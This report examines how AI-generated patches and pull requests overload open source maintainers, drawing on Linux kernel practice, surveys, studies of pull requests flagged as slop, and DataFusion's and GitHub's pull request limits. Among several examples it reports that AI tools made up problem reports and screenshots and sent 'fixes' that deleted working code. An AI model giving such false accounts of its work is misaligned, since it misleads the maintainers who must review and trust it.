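# AI-generated submissions and the strain on open source maintainers

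## How outside code enters an open source project, and why AI strains it

Anyone may read, reuse and change the code of open source software, and on most projects anyone may also propose a change to the official version. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have authority over a project or part of it and accept or reject these proposals. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's coding tools, have made proposals very easy to produce, but somebody still has to read them.

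In November 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a senior reviewer of memory management code in the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), gave up part of that work under a growing load of AI-generated patches (proposed code changes), according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. The same month Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on changes to it, wrote that AI was behind many of the latest fixes and that in one area fixes had begun to outpace new bug reports, as Linuxiac reported in *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*. Stoakes reads patches as they arrive, while Torvalds mostly sees those that others have already reviewed.

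### The route of a Linux patch

Suppose a developer finds that a network driver crashes when a cable comes loose, and writes ten lines to fix it. *How the development process works*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes what happens next. The developer emails the patch to the mailing list for networking code, where anyone can comment. Reviewers reply with objections, and the developer sends a corrected version. In the year to March 2026, single patches on that list went through an average of 1.48 versions, and sets of related patches went through 2.41 (netdev, 2026).

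Once the objections stop, the networking maintainer adds the patch to a separate copy of the kernel. Linux divides its code into subsystems, such as networking and memory management, and most have their own maintainer. Developers then combine the maintainers' copies in a trial version called linux-next to check whether the fix conflicts with anyone else's work.

Only Torvalds can merge the patch into the official code, and he seldom picks one out himself. Of more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he chose 112 directly. The rest came in batches from maintainers he trusts, who had often taken them from maintainers they trust. He looks closely at only some batches, so the maintainers below him have to do the careful reading. Each release cycle starts with about two weeks for merging new features, followed by six to ten weeks of fixes and weekly test versions before the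 release.

But many users run older versions that have the same crash. Developers therefore backport some fixes, which means applying them to stable kernels, released versions that receive fixes but no new features. The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* requires that a fix already be in the official code, be "obviously correct and tested", run to no more than 100 lines with context, and solve a real bug that bothers people. Developers usually request a backport by adding a tag to the original patch. The stable team later sends the fix to a review committee, which has 48 hours to object, and to the maintainer of the affected area, so the networking maintainer receives the same ten-line fix at least twice.

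### Email and pull requests

On GitHub, the largest site for hosting open source code, contributors submit changes through a web page instead of by email. A contributor (anyone who sends a project code or reports) copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits. The pull request's page shows the changed lines, the discussion and the results of automated tests, and a maintainer either merges the request or closes it. Collaborators, people the project has added as members, can change the code directly without a pull request, as Chiang (2026) explains in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*.

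Mailing lists and pull requests fail in different ways when submissions outpace review. A mailing list doesn't track which patches are still open, so a patch that nobody answers drops out of sight. The Linux kernel documentation advises the author to update the patch and keep sending it. A pull request stays open until somebody acts on it, so everyone can see the backlog. Linux also sets a small hurdle by expecting contributors to find the right list and maintainer before they send anything.

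GitHub's hurdles are lower. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang compares its notifications to a message inbox open to strangers, where any outsider can take up a maintainer's attention. ezyang draws on long experience of guiding outside changes into PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Maintainers who work by email also face heavy traffic. The networking list carried 94,642 messages in the year to March 2026, about 259 a day, for 8,977 changes that went in.

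### Who pays for the work

Companies pay people to write most changes to the Linux kernel. LWN, a news site that follows kernel development, counted 227 employers whose staff contributed to version 6.19. Intel's staff wrote 11.1% of the changes and Google's wrote 7.7%. People with no employer wrote 3.9%, and people whose affiliation LWN could not determine wrote another 9.8%.

Those shares count changes written, not the separate work of reviewing other people's changes. Most maintainers "also have day jobs", according to a reminder to impatient contributors in the kernel's own guide. LWN found a reviewer's tag on 51.4% of changes in version 6.16 (2025), though the maintainers who accepted the rest may still have read them carefully. The load can also be very uneven. One reviewer, Charles Keepax, checked 310 changes during the 70-day 6.19 cycle.

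Across open source as a whole, pay is less common. *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* is based on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers. In the survey, 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, but only 47% reported no pay at all when given a list of income sources, so some of the "unpaid" evidently earn a little. Maintenance was part of a salaried job for 24%, according to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*. Tidelift was paying 19% of the respondents, so the sample probably makes pay look more common than it is.

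In September 2026, six authors writing for the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, linked this thin funding to AI. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* reports their figures. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024. The Apache Software Foundation, their example of an organisation that runs on volunteers and sponsorship, took in $2.4 million, less than 1% of that. Most users pay nothing, although by one Harvard Business School estimate firms would spend 3.5 times more on software without open source.

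The comparison of the two foundations is rough, since a foundation's income is not its maintainers' pay, and employers pay much of the cost of kernel work. But the ACM paper's argument about AI does not depend on that comparison. AI tools write code and find flaws fast, and people still have to assess the added submissions even if better models improve their quality. Each fix then creates more work downstream, because an application built from many open source components needs every one of them patched and re-released in turn.

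### What a reviewer checks that tests do not

Automated tests run a program and compare its behavior with what someone specified in advance. They are good at catching changes that break expected behavior, but a change can pass every test and still be a bad idea.

AI-generated submissions strain maintainers partly because the problem they fix may not exist. Say an AI tool reports that two parts of a program could collide if they ran at the same instant, and supplies a fix. The fix compiles and the tests pass, but they also passed before the fix, so someone has to trace through the code to see whether the collision can ever happen. The rules for stable Linux kernels exclude fixes for this kind of "theoretical race condition" unless the sender explains how an attacker could exploit it.

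A patch can also work but fit the project's design poorly. It might check for a bad value in ten places, which makes the code messier, when the project's approach is to reject the value once, at the point of entry. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) describes reviewers seeing more and more submissions that look clean at first glance but lack architectural context or proper testing.

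The last worry is who will maintain the code after it is merged. Kernel developers expect whoever wrote a change to stay responsible for it, and they think poorly of people who disappear after the merge. If the contributor never understood the code, the maintainer becomes responsible for it as soon as it is merged.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, use "reviewability" to mean whether a pull request comes with enough context, evidence and human engagement to make reviewing it worthwhile. This differs from correctness, since a correct change can be very hard to review if the contributor gives no reason for it, and an unfinished one can be easy if the contributor says what is missing. In their survey of 239 people with review experience, from 31 countries, respondents did not consider AI authorship alone a reason to reject a pull request. They wanted a limited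 scope, a project-specific reason for the change, checks beyond the automated tests, answers to their questions and a person who would take responsibility for the result. These are stated reactions, many of them to scenarios, and reviewers may be less patient in practice when two hundred pull requests are waiting.

### Cheap to write, slow to judge

Before LLMs, writing a plausible patch took some knowledge of the project and a fair amount of time. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) argues that this effort held the review burden down. It also let a maintainer assume that someone who had spent a weekend on a fix cared about it and would probably answer questions. Mistakes showed mentors what a newcomer had misunderstood, and one mentor quoted in the study complained that LLMs now smear over those gaps. AI removes most of the work of writing a patch, and with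 it most of what maintainers could infer from that work, but reviewing the patch takes roughly as much work as before.

Outside contributors have always taken more of maintainers' time than their code alone would justify, and maintainers put up with it partly because a few of them stay. A study by Pinto and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects and produced 1.7% of the changes. AI has increased the number of submissions and made them more polished. GitHub has called 2025 open source's "Eternal September", after the month in 1993 when newcomers began arriving on Usenet forums in a constant stream. Lucy Liu, a maintainer in Sydney, told Information Age that "AI can generate a lot of code, and the bottleneck is now review."

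Some invented numbers show how quickly the queue gets away from people. Suppose a project receives 40 submissions a week and each takes 45 minutes to review. That is 30 hours of work. Suppose also that it has 10 hours of reviewer time, which is not stingy: most of the unpaid maintainers in Tidelift's survey gave their projects ten hours a week or less. The backlog then grows each week by

submissions − (reviewer hours ÷ hours per review) = 40 − (10 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 27.

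After a year, nearly 1,400 submissions are waiting, and clearing them would take two years even if no new ones arrived. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Reviews per week | Weekly growth of backlog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 27 |
| Submissions fall to 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Each review takes 30 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| Each review takes 15 minutes | 40 | 0 |
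| A second reviewer adds 10 hours | 27 | 13 |
| A third reviewer adds 10 more | 40 | 0 |

Even if submissions fell by half, the project's review queue would keep growing. To hold it steady with a single change, the project would have to cut submissions by two thirds, review them three times as fast, or triple reviewer time. None of these changes would clear the existing backlog.

One way to keep up is triage, which means sorting submissions by validity and urgency before working on them in detail. If a reviewer could spot 30 of the 40 as hopeless in five minutes each, those would take two and a half hours and the other ten would take seven and a half, exactly filling the ten hours available that week. Triage used to be fairly easy because careless work looked careless. Now a polished description and passing tests can turn a five-minute rejection back into a 45-minute one, so plausible submissions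 do damage out of proportion to their number.

AI can also reduce the time maintainers spend reading code. ezyang recommends coding agents, AI systems that write and test code with little direction, for mechanical checks and for finishing a promising change without another round of messages. In Techstrong TV's *AI Agents Ease Open Source Maintainer Burdens*, Madelyn Olson, who works on the Valkey project, describes maintainers who use AI to triage pull requests and backport fixes. How much time this saves depends on how much the maintainer trusts the tool. Aaron Powell of Microsoft, another maintainer who spoke to Information Age, is less critical of code he knows a person wrote, which implies that he spends more time on each AI-written change.

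### Wrong, unwanted and useful submissions

News reports often use "AI slop", the maintainers' term for low-quality AI-generated submissions, to mean all the AI-generated submissions they receive. It helps to distinguish submissions that are wrong, those that are correct but unwanted, and those that are correct and useful but still take maintainers' time.

Mentors quoted by Afroz and colleagues described AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist, and an invented problem report followed by a "fix" that deleted large blocks of working code, supposedly to improve speed. Better triage helps with wrong submissions like these, as does asking for evidence, such as steps that reproduce the bug.

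Open source projects received unwanted submissions before AI. The kernel's guide for newcomers discourages patches that only correct spelling or minor style, because they distract other developers. Other unwanted submissions duplicate work in progress or take the project in a direction its maintainers have not chosen. Tests will not flag these submissions, and a better model would not necessarily produce fewer of them, because nothing is wrong with the code. Contributors could spare themselves and the maintainers this wasted work by asking before they write the code.

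Useful submissions also add to maintainers' work. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open source projects between April and October 2025. In October 2026, Torvalds wrote of a new "AI normal" in the kernel, with many small fixes to error-handling code, as Phoronix reported in *Linux 7.3-rc6 Released*. Maintainers want fixes like these, but someone still has to review each one, and it may need revision and sometimes a backport. Filtering out bad code doesn't shorten the queue of good fixes, and rejecting good fixes to save time leaves the bugs in place. To shorten the queue without doing so, projects need more reviewer hours or faster reviews.

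## How much low-quality AI code arrives: a survey and studies of pull requests

In October 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open source projects, published a survey in which respondents estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests were AI slop. The same year, three researchers searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects and found only 76 where maintainers had labeled any pull request as AI slop. The survey probably exaggerates the amount of slop because it used people's impressions of their own queues, and the researchers' count misses most of it because it relied on labels.

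### The Linux Foundation survey

The survey had 234 respondents, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, sponsored it (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). It's hard to say which way that would bias the results, since Red Hat sells AI products and also employs many maintainers.

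A bigger concern is that the sample is not random, because the Linux Foundation recruited respondents through an open call on its website. The opening page of its *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* invited anyone who contributed to or maintained open source software, whether or not they used AI. The survey took 15 to 20 minutes, was available in English, Chinese and Japanese, and offered a discount on the foundation's training courses as a reward. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more willing to spend that time than people who send dozens of careless pull requests.

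Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, or 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Among maintainers, 59% had seen contributions increase since generative AI became popular, and the figure was 69% on large projects. Carter, who leads the foundation's research, adds that 64% of maintainers on large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Burnout had overtaken code quality as their main worry.

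The difference between large projects and the rest could be partly chance. If all 234 respondents had been maintainers, the 59% would have a margin of error of about six points either way, and the actual margin is larger because some were not. If 60 respondents worked on large projects, the margin on the 69% would be about 12 points.

### A quarter of what?

Accounts of the survey differ on what the 25% refers to. Carter describes it as the share of all incoming pull requests that are both low-quality and AI-generated. Help Net Security writes "low quality or AI-generated", which would also include good AI-written code and bad human code. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial reduce a la mitad el tiempo para escribir código* (2026) first applies the figure only to AI-generated pull requests. If half of a project's pull requests came from AI, that would mean one in eight of all its pull requests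 was low-quality AI code. Root.cz's *Linux Foundation odhaduje, že čtvrtina nových pull requestů je nekvalitní AI slop* applies the figure to the Linux kernel, but the survey did not single out the kernel, which takes most of its patches by email rather than through pull requests.

Carter's version is the one to use because it comes from the organisation that ran the survey. It still describes an estimate. The headline of the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* conveys this only loosely, with its wording that the pull requests "are Considered AI Slop".

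An average of estimates can also differ a lot from the share of all pull requests that are slop. Suppose one project receives 10 pull requests a month, none of them slop, and another receives 190, half of them slop. The average of the two shares is 25%, but 95 of the 200 pull requests, or 48%, are slop. If busier projects get more slop, as the survey suggests, an average that counts every respondent equally will be too low.

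Memory probably inflates the estimates, though, because a maintainer who closed three absurd pull requests this week is likely to remember them better than the twelve ordinary ones that were merged without trouble. Nobody checked the survey's estimates against the projects' actual queues, so the 25% is best read as a sign of how bad the problem feels to respondents.

### Rules, trust and time saved

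More than half of the projects had no AI policy when the survey ran. Of all projects, 35% had a policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, 10% banned them, 23% planned to write a policy, and 32% had none and planned none. Among existing policies, 76% made contributors responsible for testing their code and reading it line by line, and as many required them to disclose AI use. Help Net Security reports that about one in five contributors never mention using AI.

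Most maintainers (71%) agreed that AI had made it easier to start contributing. Only 12% thought it had improved trust in their community, while 53% disagreed. The 53% could include maintainers who saw no change in trust, so it doesn't measure how many communities lost trust.

Of the maintainers, 46% said AI had increased newcomers' need for mentoring. Carter reports that 22% saw a decrease, but Infobae and ITmedia's *PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた* both put that figure at 32%. Since 46%, 22% and 32% add up to 100%, the 32% may well be the maintainers who saw no change.

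Respondents estimated that AI cut the time they spent writing code by 52% on average. Contributors estimated 58%, while maintainers reported saving about a quarter of their time on evaluating and discussing proposals. People who use AI also said it cut their review time by more than 40%, according to Help Net Security. However, 64% of large projects' maintainers reported longer reviews. Both could be true if AI helps a reviewer read each version faster but the submissions need more rounds of correction. Savings were smaller on harder work, and 21% said AI made the most complex tasks slower.

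Only 16% used the saved time to reduce their total hours in open source, while 63% put some of it into new features, which someone then has to review.

### Pull requests that maintainers marked as slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, relied on maintainers' own judgments. They searched the titles and labels of pull requests in 10,000 popular, mature repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) for terms such as "slop", "ai spam" and "rejected ai". Titles can show a maintainer's judgment because some maintainers rename an offending pull request before closing it. Raskin checked the 1,959 matches by hand and removed 173, such as cases where "slop" meant something else, which left 1,786.

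The earliest pull request that maintainers flagged dates from July 2024. They flagged only a handful a month until the late summer of 2025, then 13 from September and 50 from October. The study puts the turning point in mid-2025, but most of the growth came in 2026, when the monthly count rose from 62 in January to 342 in May. It then levelled off, with 327 in June and 335 in July, the last month of data.

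Two projects accounted for 42% of the cases. Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line tools, had 291. Half of the 76 projects had four or fewer. One busy team's decision to start using a label could therefore change the overall trend.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a study from before AI coding tools, in which projects merged 85% of pull requests. The difference is weak evidence about quality, because a maintainer who calls something slop has usually already decided not to merge it. The speed of rejection is more informative, with half of the rejected pull requests closed within about six and a half hours. The typical one drew a single comment.

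The flagged pull requests were also smaller than the complaints might suggest. The median one changed two files, the same as in the older study, and added 33 lines, though a few enormous submissions pulled the average up to more than 1,400 added lines. Two thirds linked to an existing issue, meaning a bug report or request on the project's page.

Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 14% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. This looks much worse than the result of the Linux Foundation survey, in which 61% of contributors said they carefully read and fully tested AI-generated code before sending it. But the two groups of contributors may hardly overlap. The flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which sent only one, though one account sent 52.

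Maintainers gave many reasons for flagging or closing pull requests, sometimes several for the same pull request. The table shows the ten most common reasons.

| Maintainers' reason | All 76 projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated, nothing more specific | 117 | 79 |
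| Change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Contributor's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 | 56 |

Raskin and colleagues counted 439 pull requests that got no explanation, about a quarter of the total, and 339 of those came from Transformers and Click. This count doesn't support their statement that most of the pull requests got no explanation.

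A script can check for missing tests or a broken rule, and in some projects bots already close pull requests on those grounds. Deciding that a change makes no sense takes someone who knows the project. "Looked AI-generated" is the least reliable reason on the list, since it could apply to a beginner with a stilted writing style. Only 4% of contributors protested, which Raskin and colleagues take as partial reassurance that maintainers were judging correctly. But this is weak evidence, because a newcomer whose honest first attempt is labelled slop may leave without protesting.

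### Submissions to 294 projects

The label count depends on maintainers bothering to label. Afroz and colleagues avoided that problem by looking at all pull requests, whether or not AI was involved.

They first looked at what people were saying in 24 Reddit threads, 12 blog posts and 13 threads on a mailing list for open source mentors. Complaints about volume were the most common, appearing in 77 passages. Poor quality came up in 35, and projects closing themselves off to newcomers in 33. One mentor wrote that their organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. On Reddit, people blamed a tough job market in which a busy GitHub profile helps a résumé. Maintainers who are coping well have little reason to post about it, so these sources are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

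Afroz and colleagues then collected three years of records from 294 popular projects that welcome newcomers. They fitted a statistical model to 2023 and 2024, projected it through 2025 as if nothing had changed, and compared the projection with what happened. There were 6.8% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 extra a week across all the projects, and the share merged was 1% lower than projected. Both changes are modest, although the paper's title compares slop to a DDoS attack, in which an attacker floods a server with so many requests that it stops working.

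People who submitted more than once to the same project sent nearly all of the extra pull requests, about 497 a week. One-time contributors sent only about 25 more a week than expected, but their merge rate fell from roughly one in two to two in five, which was 18% below the projection. Their code may have got worse, or maintainers may have become quicker to reject pull requests from people they don't know.

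A single project can also substantially change the total. Weekly pull requests to Kibana, Elastic's data dashboard, rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 is about a third the size of the whole excess.

The method can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth. As a check, Afroz and colleagues reran the model as if the change had come in January 2024. It correctly detected nothing unusual in pull requests but did detect changes in issues, so their findings on issues are less reliable. The data also end in December 2025, just before flagged slop rose sharply.

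The survey and the label count are far apart. The 294 projects received about 34,000 pull requests a month over the three years. If a quarter were slop, that would be 8,500 a month, about 25 times what maintainers flagged across 10,000 projects in July 2026. A quarter is probably too high for these projects, because regular contributors send most of their pull requests. But even 5% would be 1,700 a month, about five times the number flagged, so the labels must be missing most of the slop.

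Maintainers' responses will widen that gap, because closing a pull request without comment takes them the least effort and leaves researchers almost nothing to count. After interviewing 11 maintainers, Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open source practitioners which defences they would be likely to adopt. Of these, 73% were likely to adopt stricter automated checks, and 71% were likely to close submissions with obvious red flags without reviewing them. Only 34% would try to expand triage by rotating the job or inviting the community to help, which needs more people.

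### Pull requests that agents wrote

Plenty of AI-generated code is fine, but studies of slop exclude it by design. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) covers both good and bad code, in 33,707 pull requests that coding agents wrote for 2,807 projects. The data come from a collection described in July 2025. The pull requests were mostly written by the versions of OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Devin available then, with a few hundred from Claude 3.5. These agents are well behind those of late 2026, so their success and failure rates are mainly of historical interest.

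Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests within a minute. That is too short to review a stranger's code, so the speed is weak evidence for Dao and colleagues' view that agents do well on narrow tasks. Codex accounts for about 98% of these merges. Projects merged 43% of its pull requests within a minute, against 0.1% of Copilot's. Most likely, people with merge rights ran Codex on their own projects, checked the result before opening the pull request, and then merged it themselves. The fast merges are therefore little reassurance to maintainers with a queue of pull requests from outsiders.

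Projects accepted 68.7% of the pull requests that took longer than a minute. Some of the others ended in what Dao and colleagues call ghosting, where a person gives feedback, no new code follows for 14 days and the project rejects the pull request. The paper describes this as a frequent failure, but its overall rate is 3.8% of rejected pull requests with human feedback, though the rate for Codex was 10%. The definition leaves out pull requests that stay open, so the real rate may be higher. The agent isn't necessarily at fault, since the person running it may have lost interest and never passed the feedback on.

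Dao and colleagues also trained a model to predict which pull requests would take the most effort to review, defined as the fifth with the most reviews and comments. It uses only information available when the pull request opens, mainly the number of lines changed, the types of files and whether the description contains a plan. Given one high-effort pull request and one ordinary one, the model ranked the high-effort one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On projects it had not been trained on, this dropped to 83%. A maintainer who checked only the fifth that the model ranked highest would find 69% of the high-effort pull requests.

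A model that used the descriptions scored 52%, barely better than guessing. This fits maintainers' accounts of polished descriptions that reveal nothing about the code.

The predictor would be less useful against slop. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging pull requests that add more than 500 lines, but the median pull request in Raskin and colleagues' collection added 33. A pull request that takes a lot of work to review may be a large and valuable change that deserves forty comments, while slop often gets one comment and a quick rejection. A project worried about its total workload should care more about the pull requests that take the most work, and the predictor could at least warn reviewers to set aside time for them.

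Counts of AI-written code that projects have accepted are also inconclusive. The analyst firm RedMonk examined about 24,000 changes that 15 critical projects accepted in the first half of 2026 and found proof of AI authorship for less than 1% of them. The true share is almost certainly higher, because many people leave no trace of the tool they used. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found agents listed as co-authors on 10% of pull requests across a million repositories in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025, while the share of rejected code fell. That count also depends on disclosure, and people who credit their AI tool are probably more careful than those who hide it.

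### Why less flagged slop can mean more work

These studies looked at submissions, labels, comments or impressions. None of them measured the time people spent reviewing code, which can rise while any of those measures falls.

Labels are the easiest to misread, because a maintainer who is tired of arguing may stop labelling slop and just close it. GitHub also lets projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open, or turn pull requests off altogether. Either setting can lower the number of pull requests without improving the code that people want to send. Some pull requests also disappear before they can be studied, and seven of those that Raskin and colleagues had collected were gone from GitHub by the time they came to read them.

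Better AI tools could have the same effect, because obvious slop is quick to reject. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests in a month. Thirty are obvious slop that takes five minutes each to close, and the other 70 take 45 minutes each to review, for a total of 55 hours. A year later, the tools have improved, so only 10 of the 100 are obvious slop and the other 90 need a proper review. The total rises by 13 hours, to about 68, even though flagged slop has fallen by two thirds.

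The total number of submissions may also change. Pull requests to Apache DataFusion, a query engine for large datasets, kept increasing after May 2026, when flagged slop levelled off elsewhere. By April 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer tool curl, said the project was no longer getting AI slop security reports, while good reports made with AI's help kept increasing.

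## Apache DataFusion and limits on pull requests per person

Apache DataFusion is a query engine that developers build into databases and other data tools. It had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, DataFusion maintainer Andrew Lamb (2026) describes how the project responded. The number of accounts opening their first DataFusion pull request each month more than tripled between June and October, so more work was clearly arriving, and slower reviewing alone would not explain the backlog.

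On 3 September one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500. Lamb concludes that most of the new pull requests almost certainly came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human checking. His conclusion is hard to doubt for the accounts he describes, but it is an experienced reviewer's guess about the queue as a whole, since he doesn't say how many of the 500 came from such accounts.

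### From owing a review to matching effort

Lamb used to treat contributors as he would want a project to treat him. Anyone who sent a change had made the effort to learn DataFusion, its programming language (Rust) and the project's procedures, so he thought the maintainers owed that person a review. He gave newcomers priority because the project needed more people to write code and because helping them learn would strengthen the community over time.

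This stopped working once the maintainers had more to review than they could read. Lamb found that so demotivating that he questioned the future of open source. He now tries to match his effort to the author's, so he no longer gives a pull request made with a one-sentence prompt the attention he would give a week of work.

Lamb wrote in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (October 2026) that the old approach had also begun to hurt people he already knew. Newcomers' pull requests took so much of his time that longtime contributors often waited weeks for a review. Larger projects also slowed down, including work on the order in which DataFusion combines tables. He admits that some of the delay comes from his own habit of starting too many things at once.

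He now gives priority to four kinds of pull request:

- those from people who actually use the software, because they can tell whether a change is useful and have a reason to see it through
- those from people who have contributed before
- those that other contributors have already approved
- those from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record on other projects

### Review comments answered by an AI

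Lamb is especially frustrated when he writes a review comment and within minutes gets what looks like an unedited AI reply. He calls the person relaying it a "meat proxy". According to the blogger Willison (2026), Niklas Gruhn proposed the term in August 2026 for people who blindly paste AI output to their colleagues.

Reviewing a pull request used to both improve the code and teach the contributor. If the contributor pastes Lamb's comment into an AI tool and pastes the answer back, the code may still improve, but the contributor learns nothing and the next pull request will need the same comments. Lamb could have given the comment to an AI tool himself and had the answer sooner, and he knows the code well enough to notice if it was wrong. He had already made this argument in a January mailing list message, signed Andrew (2026), after another developer complained about contributors who didn't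 understand their own code and answered questions with more incorrect AI text.

Under the account name alamb, Lamb discussed a draft of DataFusion's AI policy that asked authors to understand the core ideas of a change end to end, defend the design during review, and point out anything they were unsure of. Other projects have similar rules. For example, Hanakai's *AI contribution policy* warns newcomers that passing a maintainer's feedback to an LLM "won't help anyone grow".

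Maintainers can't easily tell who is doing this. A fast, fluent reply is suspicious, but someone who understands the code and writes poor English might also ask an AI tool to word the answer. A maintainer who wrongly suspects that person rejects an honest pull request.

### What DataFusion changed

After a public discussion, the project limited everyone without write access (permission to change the code directly) to three open pull requests at a time. Pull requests marked as unfinished drafts don't count. Someone with ten ideas now has to pick three and explain why they matter, and Lamb uses those choices to decide where to spend his time.

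In its AI policy, the project now also asks agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers are quicker to close those that lack it. AI-assisted work is still welcome if a person supervises the particular task, according to Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide*.

Lamb had always been reluctant to close pull requests, but he changed his mind when he decided that some contributors were in effect stealing his attention. A script now labels accounts as "Prolific Author" if they send many pull requests and probably put little effort into each one. Maintainers close these accounts' pull requests much sooner when review comments go unanswered or the replies are clearly unedited AI output.

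DataFusion also had long waits for automated tests. The Apache Software Foundation provides computing time for its projects' automated testing, and DataFusion's tests used to start within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. The project moved most testing to contributors' forks, their own copies of the project on GitHub, where it uses the contributors' computing allowance. DataFusion's own machines run only quick checks at first, then the full tests just before a merge. Waiting times fell back to minutes. This is the clearest success of all the changes, although it saved computing time rather than reviewers' time.

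Lamb also asks for changes much more often, even on pull requests that someone else has approved, partly because maintainers increasingly rely only on an AI reviewer's approval when they approve code. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 before the project merged it, and the final version showed much more clearly how the program's behavior would change. Another shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read its long comments and put them in their own words. In a third case, several people sent patches for particular kinds of subquery (a query inside another query), and each patch introduced bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution.

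Lamb picked these examples because they went well, and he doesn't say how often his requests failed. The examples also took several rounds of review, which is worth doing for better code but won't shorten the queue of pull requests.

The limit was in place by 19 October, but on 1 December Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and that he didn't expect this to change. It might have climbed faster without the limit, though there is no way to tell from one project's total.

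A limit per person was unlikely to hold down the total while the number of people was rising so fast. With three pull requests each, 167 people can fill a queue of 500. The limit also doesn't count drafts. DataFusion automatically turns a pull request into a draft after 14 days without activity if it has failed tests, conflicts with newer code or an unanswered request for changes. An author whose three pull requests have become drafts can then open three more.

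### GitHub's tools for maintainers

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* outlined its plans for helping maintainers in February 2026. GitHub had already released several features, including options to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. It promised that maintainers would soon be able to delete pull requests. It was also considering automated triage against a project's own guidelines, and a rule that every pull request must link to an existing issue.

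The linking rule would probably have done little against slop, since two thirds of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected already linked to an issue. GitHub did not include the rule in the list of coming features it published in June. By then, archiving had replaced deletion. Archiving hides a pull request from the main list but keeps a record, because some organisations can't legally delete pull requests.

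On 17 June GitHub introduced the kind of limit that DataFusion uses. Maintainers set the number and can exempt people they trust (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Anyone who reaches the limit must wait for a merge or close a pull request before opening another. Pull requests that an AI agent opens count toward its user's limit, so running more agents doesn't raise it. In August GitHub let organisations set one limit for all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

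Maintainers can also restrict who opens issues, or turn issues off, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026). Otherwise someone who reached a pull request limit could file bug reports instead.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three maintainers who like the feature, but it includes no before-and-after measurements of noise to support its title. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says the feature has made his team want to review pull requests again, because they know the sender hasn't just opened five or ten pieces of slop. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux, says enthusiastic users were already sending many pull requests that needed nearly identical review, and AI made the problem worse. These accounts of using the feature are believable, but GitHub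 chose whom to quote.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, had a less encouraging experience with its limit of seven open pull requests per person, which it set after a surge of automated ones. When a developer from another project asked how it had gone, Evgeni replied in *SciPy limit the number of open PRs* that he knew of no harm and no significant benefit. He thought SciPy's problem might not have been bad enough for the limit to matter, and that a tighter one would probably do more. But limits of one had made him feel unwelcome on projects where he contributes only occasionally.

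Other projects have chosen very different limits. MapServer, which publishes maps on the web, set a limit of three in July because agents were sending pull requests that Rouault was unwilling to review (Rouault, 2026, *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*). GRASS, another mapping project, allows 20. Choinière wanted to stop any one account from flooding the project without hindering regular contributors (Choinière, 2026, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*). He left the exemption list empty so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a regular contributor's account.

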